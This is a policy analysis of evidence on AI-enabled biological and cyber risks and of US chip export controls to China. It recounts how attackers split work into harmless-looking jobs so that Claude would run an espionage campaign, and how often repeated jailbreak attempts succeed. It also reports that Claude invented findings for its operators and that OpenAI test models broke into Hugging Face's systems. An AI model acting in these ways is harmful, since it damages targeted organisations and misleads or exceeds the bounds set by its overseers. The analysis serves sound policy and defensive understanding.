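In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports the same two judgements for that model. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic thought these limited its ability to stand in for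 scarce experts.

These findings do not contradict the laboratory trial, because Anthropic was judging newer models and considering users with basic technical training rather than beginners. Its remark about well-resourced attackers also concerns a different danger from the one in Biden's 2023 order, which referred to help for non-experts. Well-resourced attackers are more likely to be governments or to have government backing. The most capable models may therefore strengthen the state-rivalry argument about biological weapons as well as the misuse argument.

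But these are self-assessments. Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and sells the models. It also changed its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026 (*Risk Report*, 2026), so its judgements before and after may not be directly comparable. The company has a commercial reason to play down dangers that would delay a release. Critics could also suspect it of exaggerating them, since calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful and supports Anthropic's calls for stronger regulation.

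An outsider can check whether a company's judgements are at least consistent. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi noted that Opus 5 looked slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, which is sold to the public with more safeguards as Fable 5. The blogger asked why Fable 5 needed the strictest biology filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic answered that Opus 5 had other limitations, such as spending effort on unproductive checks of its own work. Two weeks later, Anthropic relaxed the filters on Fable 5 too.

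### Checks from outside the companies

There has been little independent testing of these claims. For Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, Anthropic used expert testers, automated tests and two uplift trials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among that model's outside testers. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic cites outside testing to support its judgement about automated AI research, but none for biology.

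Governments have done some of this testing. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, began testing in July 2024 how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the main models could reliably write instructions for assembling viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. The institute's finding is stronger evidence than a company's word, but it concerns what models can write, and the laboratory trial showed that this can be very different from what a beginner can do.

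Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab will need to show that it can publish unfavourable findings about the companies that supply much of its money.

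Two further trials found no clear danger. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* paper (July 2026) describes a trial with 527 teams in which AI assistance stayed below the paper's danger threshold overall. Biological weapons raised the least concern of the four types tested, which also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Reflection's Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, instead of with the internet alone. Kimi K3 is the right baseline for a release decision because people can already download it. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to be conclusive. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable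 models.

Evidence of misuse is also limited. In October 2026 Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked several people who may have been trying to use pathogens as weapons. Some of the requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories abroad, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of the newspaper's reporting. A blocked request does not show what the person intended, or whether an answer would have helped. In the same article Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thought that chat models had so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as models designed for biology improve.

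### Biological design tools and computing power

Biological design tools are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, and they produce new sequences instead of written advice. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, had helped them compose complete genomes. The scientists had to build and test the designs in a laboratory to find the sixteen that became working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people.

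These design tools mainly help people who already know how to use their output, so they matter most for trained teams trying to make a new weapon, while chat models matter more for beginners trying to make a known one. This distinction may become less clear as chat models learn to operate design tools for their users.

Design tools need much less computing power to train. Developers commonly estimate training compute with this rule:

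operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Evo 1 has seven billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, which took roughly 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would need about a year to do this, and 100 would need less than four days. The largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 2 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold at which the diffusion rule controlled model weights. A buyer with the 1,700 H100s that the rule allowed without a licence could have trained it in under six weeks.

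Controls on computing power can therefore limit who trains a frontier chat model, but they do little to limit who trains biological design tools. Officials could set the limit lower, as Biden did with his reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, but Evo 1 falls below that threshold. A limit low enough to cover Evo 1 would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research. It would share a weakness of Biden's threshold, which applied regardless of which organisms the data came from.

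The case for limiting compute is stronger for chat models, because the ones that worry developers most are among the most expensive to train. A country's developers will probably take longer to reach the level of Mythos 5 if they cannot get enough chips. That delay would not stop someone from using an American model or downloading an open-weight one.

### Controls closer to the harm

Other controls apply when someone asks for help or tries to obtain materials. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind block suspicious questions, monitor accounts and vet people seeking access to more advanced abilities. Unlike chip controls, these measures can treat a vaccine researcher and an unknown customer differently, but they also block some legitimate requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports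 that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 per cent because the model had been stopping too many harmless ones. Anthropic continued to block sensitive work in fields such as virology. Such filters do not protect weights that a company has published.

Screening synthetic DNA orders avoids that problem because it works the same way whichever model the customer used. It also places little burden on AI developers or chip companies. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter asking for stricter controls on DNA synthesis.

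The US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA by November 2026, more than a year after Trump's deadline for a new framework. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

As design tools improve, suppliers will need to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does instead of only checking it against a list, and AI may also help with that. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, presents a strategy with several layers of defence, so that if someone gets past one, another may still stop them.

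Screening DNA orders is much weaker against a government, which can make DNA in its own laboratories. Chip controls are a poor substitute, because a state weapons programme could train a model the size of Evo 1 on a few dozen chips in under two weeks. The programme would also need skilled staff, secure laboratories and dangerous samples, but those are matters for intelligence agencies, arms control and the older export controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment.

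## Evidence on AI and cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks have already happened, so claims about AI misuse are easier to test for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Researchers can also run a whole cyberattack in a simulated network, without growing organisms or buying materials, so they do not have to guess how useful written advice would be in practice.

When BIS listed "cyber attacks" among the military uses of frontier models in October 2023, it did not explain how a model would help. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that until 2025, the documented misuse was mostly help with phishing messages, malware, translation and research on targets, and people still did the break-ins.

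### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its commercial coding agent. The company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

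The operators chose the targets. Their software split each operation into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude, which explored networks, looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators claimed to be testing security for legitimate firms, and each job looked harmless by itself. The operators intervened mainly to approve important moves, such as going from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

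That percentage measures labour saved, which is only part of uplift. If people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could handle at most five to ten times as many targets. Nobody knows how many of the intrusions the group would have managed without Claude, though a state-backed team could probably have managed some. The real saving was smaller than the percentage because the operators had to check Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

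Independent analysts at IAPS and Just Security, summarized by Woodward and Rogoyski, noted that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open-source. They thought the attack was new in its coordination and volume. Anthropic agreed about the tools but thought this made the attack more worrying, because less skilled groups can copy an attack that needs no special software.

Another reason for caution is that the public account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic also named no victims, published no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own networks, and did not set out its evidence for blaming a Chinese state group. It also sees only how people use Claude, so its suggestion that attackers probably use other frontier models in the same way is an inference.

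If the attribution is right, this case counts against the argument for chip controls, because even a perfectly enforced ban on chip sales to China would not have stopped the group. It used an American model through ordinary accounts on a commercial service. It did not have to import a chip, train a model or steal any weights, because Anthropic supplied the computing power along with the model.

The same arrangement let Anthropic respond. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, though some of the intrusions had succeeded by then.

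### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release. At the same time it announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI developers and other companies. A restricted release like this lets some defenders look for flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

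Some observers doubted Anthropic's claims about how dangerous Mythos is. Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the question was still unsettled, and Woodward and Rogoyski pointed to the financial pressure behind such announcements. The best independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

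The harder test was a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

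A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's office network.

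Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap at least as wide as three against six would still appear by chance more than a third of the time.

AISI's larger set of shorter tasks gives firmer evidence of a trend. For each model, AISI estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin, but the exact size of the margin is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them.

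Anthropic chose the restricted release itself. By May the White House had drafted the order on voluntary early access that Trump signed on 2 June. Later in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to foreigners. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models' ability to find serious software flaws reportedly prompted that decision.

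### What a network without defenders can show

In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a workable route from start to finish. No defenders monitor the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing the range shows that a model can sustain a long operation, carry what it learns from one machine to the next, and recover from mistakes. It provides little evidence about whether the model could break in from outside or keep its access once a security team noticed it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

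The missing defenders could matter a great deal. Suppose a security team has a 10 per cent chance of catching an intruder at each of the 32 steps. Only 0.9³², or about 3 per cent, of otherwise successful attacks would go unnoticed. With a 2 per cent chance per step, about 52 per cent would. The same model could therefore be a serious threat to a small town council but a much smaller one to a bank. The calculation is simplified, because real alarms are not independent and catching an intruder helps only if somebody acts in time.

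Some evidence suggests that AI models are still poor at avoiding detection. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed that their attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI-testing company Irregular, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

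AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models completed the range in every run that was not cut short. The totals were 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

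The Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It answers the objection that models merely find routes the designers left for them. The objection about defenders still applies, because Zero Energy had automated protection software but no person or AI system responding to alarms.

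Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports other caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. However, a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

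Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

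OpenAI had reached its own judgement about GPT-6 Astra three months before the Zero Energy result. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in its safety policy. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

A model is Critical under this policy if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

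OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing so it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also saw it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks.

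Irregular was more reserved. It agreed that attackers could use Astra to put real systems at meaningful risk, but the abilities it observed were not enough for successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two assessments are hard to reconcile completely. They may differ partly because each organisation chose its own targets to describe as "hardened".

OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, five attempts would have a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. So OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

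A model may also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they reject the popular description of the models as rogue. Neither of the two arguments for chip controls fits this case well, because no hostile government or criminal set out to attack Hugging Face.

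### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict Mythos Preview and Astra because they had kept the weights private. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. In the meantime, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

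*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the leading US models. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5. It finished the range in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest US models. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

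The two institutes also used ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks come from recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. Counting intermediate stages, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on these tests.

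Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3 had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of challenges, but it recovered from setbacks and kept track of long attacks much better than earlier open-weight models.

The joint assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests, so these scores could change. The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal would therefore get about as much help from Kimi K3 as the testers did, but less help from an American model than they did. Kimi K3 may be more useful to someone who cannot get past the American safeguards, even though it is the weaker model.

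A gap of more than 11 steps is reassuring about China's position relative to the United States, but the single completed run matters more for assessing the risk of misuse. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success against each of ten similar networks has a 65 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each if every weight took one byte. Few people own that much hardware, but others can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks and estimates that a full attempt at the range with the smaller GLM-5.2 costs about $46.

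### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026 several governments had reported AI-assisted attacks on their systems. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. In November an attack disrupted Britain's welfare and pensions department, and Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online system for issuing export permits. Canada did not name the attackers or link the breach to the European cases, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

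These incidents caused real disruption, which no simulated range can demonstrate, but they are weaker evidence about what AI added. Officials gave few details, and "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a program that sorts search results to an agent that runs the whole break-in. The Canadian government said many of the techniques and weaknesses were already well known, but that AI helps attackers find and use them faster.

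More is known about one of the tools, ARTEX, an open-source program intended for security testing. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Its creator published it in July 2026. By November, Microsoft had seen both criminals and groups that it ties to China and North Korea using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The groups include Salt Typhoon, which had earlier spied on American telephone companies. The EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found that ARTEX was also used in the attack on the Commission (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026).

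Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. The program is noisy and by default does not conceal its activity, which should help defenders. Its main advantage is speed. A group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts the next morning would notice such an attack only after the attackers had gained that access.

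ARTEX also shows that policymakers who set controls by country can assume little about who benefits, since state spies and thieves were both using the free program within months of its release. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a second-hand account of an FBI advisory, says attackers mostly connect it to Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's. If the account is accurate, attackers in late 2026 needed American services less than GTG-1002 did a year earlier.

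### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that can find a software flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it. OpenAI is reporting the two flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 campaign. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the OpenAI agents. Restricting such models would therefore also take a tool away from defenders.

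Defenders have some natural advantages. A software company has its own source code, which outsiders often lack, and can have a model examine every line before release. When it fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to all its customers.

After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Installation can be delayed, since a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner whenever an update arrives. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

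Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. The AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski examined relied on out-of-date software, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. They conclude that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". The previously unknown flaws that Astra found, and its success on Zero Energy, weaken that conclusion for organisations facing the newest models. It probably still holds for most attacks, since an attacker has little reason to look for a new flaw when an old one works.

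Haigh advised organisations to take unneeded services off the internet, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. He admitted that none of this was new. Many organisations had this advice for years and did not follow it, which makes the point about basic failings less comforting. Some were safe mainly because they were not worth an expert's time. In March 2026, the NCSC put the cost of one full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65, so attackers can afford to try far less valuable targets.

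Safeguards on the best models also hinder defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's filters to slow or stop some legitimate security work, and it is giving defenders access to the model's advanced functions only gradually. Large software companies and banks are likely to be among the first to benefit. A small hospital or local council usually has no team that could use such a model and depends on its suppliers to find and fix flaws in its systems.

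Restricted releases therefore help most when defenders can act quickly. If comparable open-weight models arrive four to seven months later, a software company has time to fix many of the flaws that a model like Mythos Preview finds, but that is too short for a public body that needs two years to replace an old computer system.

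## Sales of the H20 and H200 chips to China, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. By August it had agreed to license the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. BIS added the H200 decision to its regulations on 15 January 2026. Officials had justified these controls as protection against a rival state, but the reversals suggest that they held to that reason less firmly when trade and revenue were also at stake.

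### The H20 decisions

The H20 was below the thresholds in the 2023 rule, so BIS restricted it by telling Nvidia directly on 9 April that the company now needed a licence to export the chip. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried the chip could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It also said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The administration changed course in July and promised to grant licences soon, according to SoylentNews. That month BIS also dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, the Congressional Research Service reports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of the magnet deal. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Trump said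 he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down.

The H20 had not changed since April. Lutnick defended the sales by calling it only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. This is a security argument, but it doesn't address the concern about supercomputers, since the H20 may still be better than anything else a Chinese laboratory can buy.

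It also fits the December decision badly. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026). Only Nvidia's Blackwell generation was more advanced, and Trump refused to let the company sell advanced Blackwell chips to China. The administration still limited which chips Nvidia could sell there, but it had loosened that limit considerably in five months.

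### The January 2026 rule

BIS previously presumed it would refuse applications to send chips like the H200 to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. The memory limit partly fills a gap in the 2022 and 2023 tests, which ignored memory.

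BIS can still refuse a sale after reviewing it. The presumption of denial also remains for shipments from other countries, and for applicants who cannot certify that:

- exports of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of what US customers have received for use at home since the chip's launch;
- the sales will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips meant for them;
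- an independent laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before export;
- the buyer has physical security and checks on who uses the chips remotely;
- the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and nobody barred on these grounds will get remote access.

The exporter must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

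The 50 per cent cap applies to each chip model separately. If US customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, and AMD would have its own allowance for the MI325X. Nvidia could not use this policy to sell another China-only design, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. The allowance for an old chip stops growing once American buyers move on to newer ones.

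The supply condition could be very strict because it covers delays to orders for any of the company's advanced chips. Nvidia might struggle to meet it while American customers are waiting for newer products. But BIS lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account and doesn't specify how long those are.

A laboratory tests a sample from each batch of chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter declared. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. Its tests cannot show who will use the chips.

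The rule's bar on military use is its weakest part as a security measure, since it depends on what the buyer tells the exporter. BIS said in 2022 that military-civil fusion makes it hard for exporters to tell civilian orders from military ones, and it does not explain why they can now do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, so the bureau cannot easily check buyers' claims itself.

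### The security reasons BIS gave

BIS wrote that it needed the change to secure the "national security benefits" of American leadership in AI. The conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States and to protect American customers' supply of chips. Because BIS classified improved national security as the rule's main direct benefit, the rule was exempt from an order that requires agencies to cut old regulations when they issue new ones.

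These reasons explain the limits on sales better than the sales themselves. BIS did not estimate how much hundreds of thousands of H200s would help China's armed forces, or explain why it could now consider approving exports that had been subject to a presumption of denial.

AI-assisted cyberattacks do not appear among the reasons, and biological weapons appear only in the standard list of prohibited uses. One condition that does bear on misuse applies when a buyer rents out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would stop those companies from publishing the weights of any model they trained on licensed H200s. BIS did not say whether it intended that, and officials would need to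 prove which chips had trained a particular model to enforce it.

### The argument for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The idea is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch suppliers. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses the revenue and experience it would gain from serving them.

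Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors. According to *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*, Patria.cz's Czech summary of Bloomberg's reporting, he said that controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to nothing, and that the market could bring in as much as $50 billion in the coming years. In this view, Chinese customers would help pay for American research.

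Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998 that placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

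The dependence argument works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent, and it has mostly declined to. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for China. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, officials reportedly told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Under that policy, Nvidia supplies chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Huawei keeps its customers for inference.

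There is better evidence that Chinese companies want the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance each told Nvidia it was interested in more than 200,000 H200s. If their engineers kept using Nvidia's software, Washington might retain some influence over the companies. But it could use that influence only by threatening to cut off supply, as it did when it restricted the H20 in April 2025, and every threat gives Beijing another reason to avoid American chips.

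The argument about research money is weak while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes outside China, though it would be stronger if demand in other countries fell. Nvidia reportedly left Chinese H200 sales out of its $1 trillion revenue plan for 2027. The satellite comparison also has a problem, because Huawei's 2026 growth came after Washington had agreed to license the H200. American restrictions may have given Huawei its start, but by 2026 Beijing's own policy was also keeping Nvidia out of China.

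### The argument against selling

In July 2025, twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, wrote to Lutnick to oppose the H20 sales. They argued that the chip was very good at inference and would relieve a shortage that was holding back Chinese AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that former officials were also concerned that Washington was exchanging security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, which it had refused to do when China asked in the past. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration was using export controls as a bargaining chip.

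The claim about computing power is sound. The H200 is useful for training because Chinese chips still lack some of its capabilities. The harm depends heavily on how many chips reach China. If the chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time, 75,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than six weeks, while 10,000 would need almost ten months.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the US government need not worry about the Chinese military using the company's chips. The Chinese government's plan to keep the H200 out of the armed forces, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies gives his claim some support, because it makes direct military purchases less likely. The plan does less to prevent indirect use, because private companies such as Alibaba often supply computing to state-owned businesses and government agencies.

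The charge of bargaining is also well supported. Officials tied H20 sales to magnets, and the H200 decision followed trade talks with China. When asked in November 2026 how hard to press Beijing, Trump said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Defenders could reply that American weapons need rare earth magnets, so trading chips for magnets may itself serve national security. This is a reasonable answer for a single exchange, but the trade creates a problem later, when Washington asks the Netherlands or Japan to give up sales for the sake of security. Their governments can reasonably ask why their companies should lose money over a danger that Washington has been willing to accept in a trade.

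### Whether the government can take a share

The Congressional Research Service identifies two possible legal obstacles to the revenue arrangements. The Constitution forbids federal taxes or duties on exports, although it allows user fees. The export control statute bars BIS from charging for considering or issuing a licence.

The government's 15 per cent share of H20 sales looks vulnerable under both the constitutional ban on export taxes and the statutory ban on export licence fees. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the service provided. A percentage of sales also depends on value. The government could argue that the payment is not a tax because Nvidia agreed to it, but if it was a condition of the licence, it looks very much like the fee that Congress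 prohibited. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published any regulation requiring the share.

The administration used a tariff for the H200. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia owes 25 per cent when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. BIS does not mention the tariff in the January rule, but the chips must be exported from the United States, so they have to pass through American customs.

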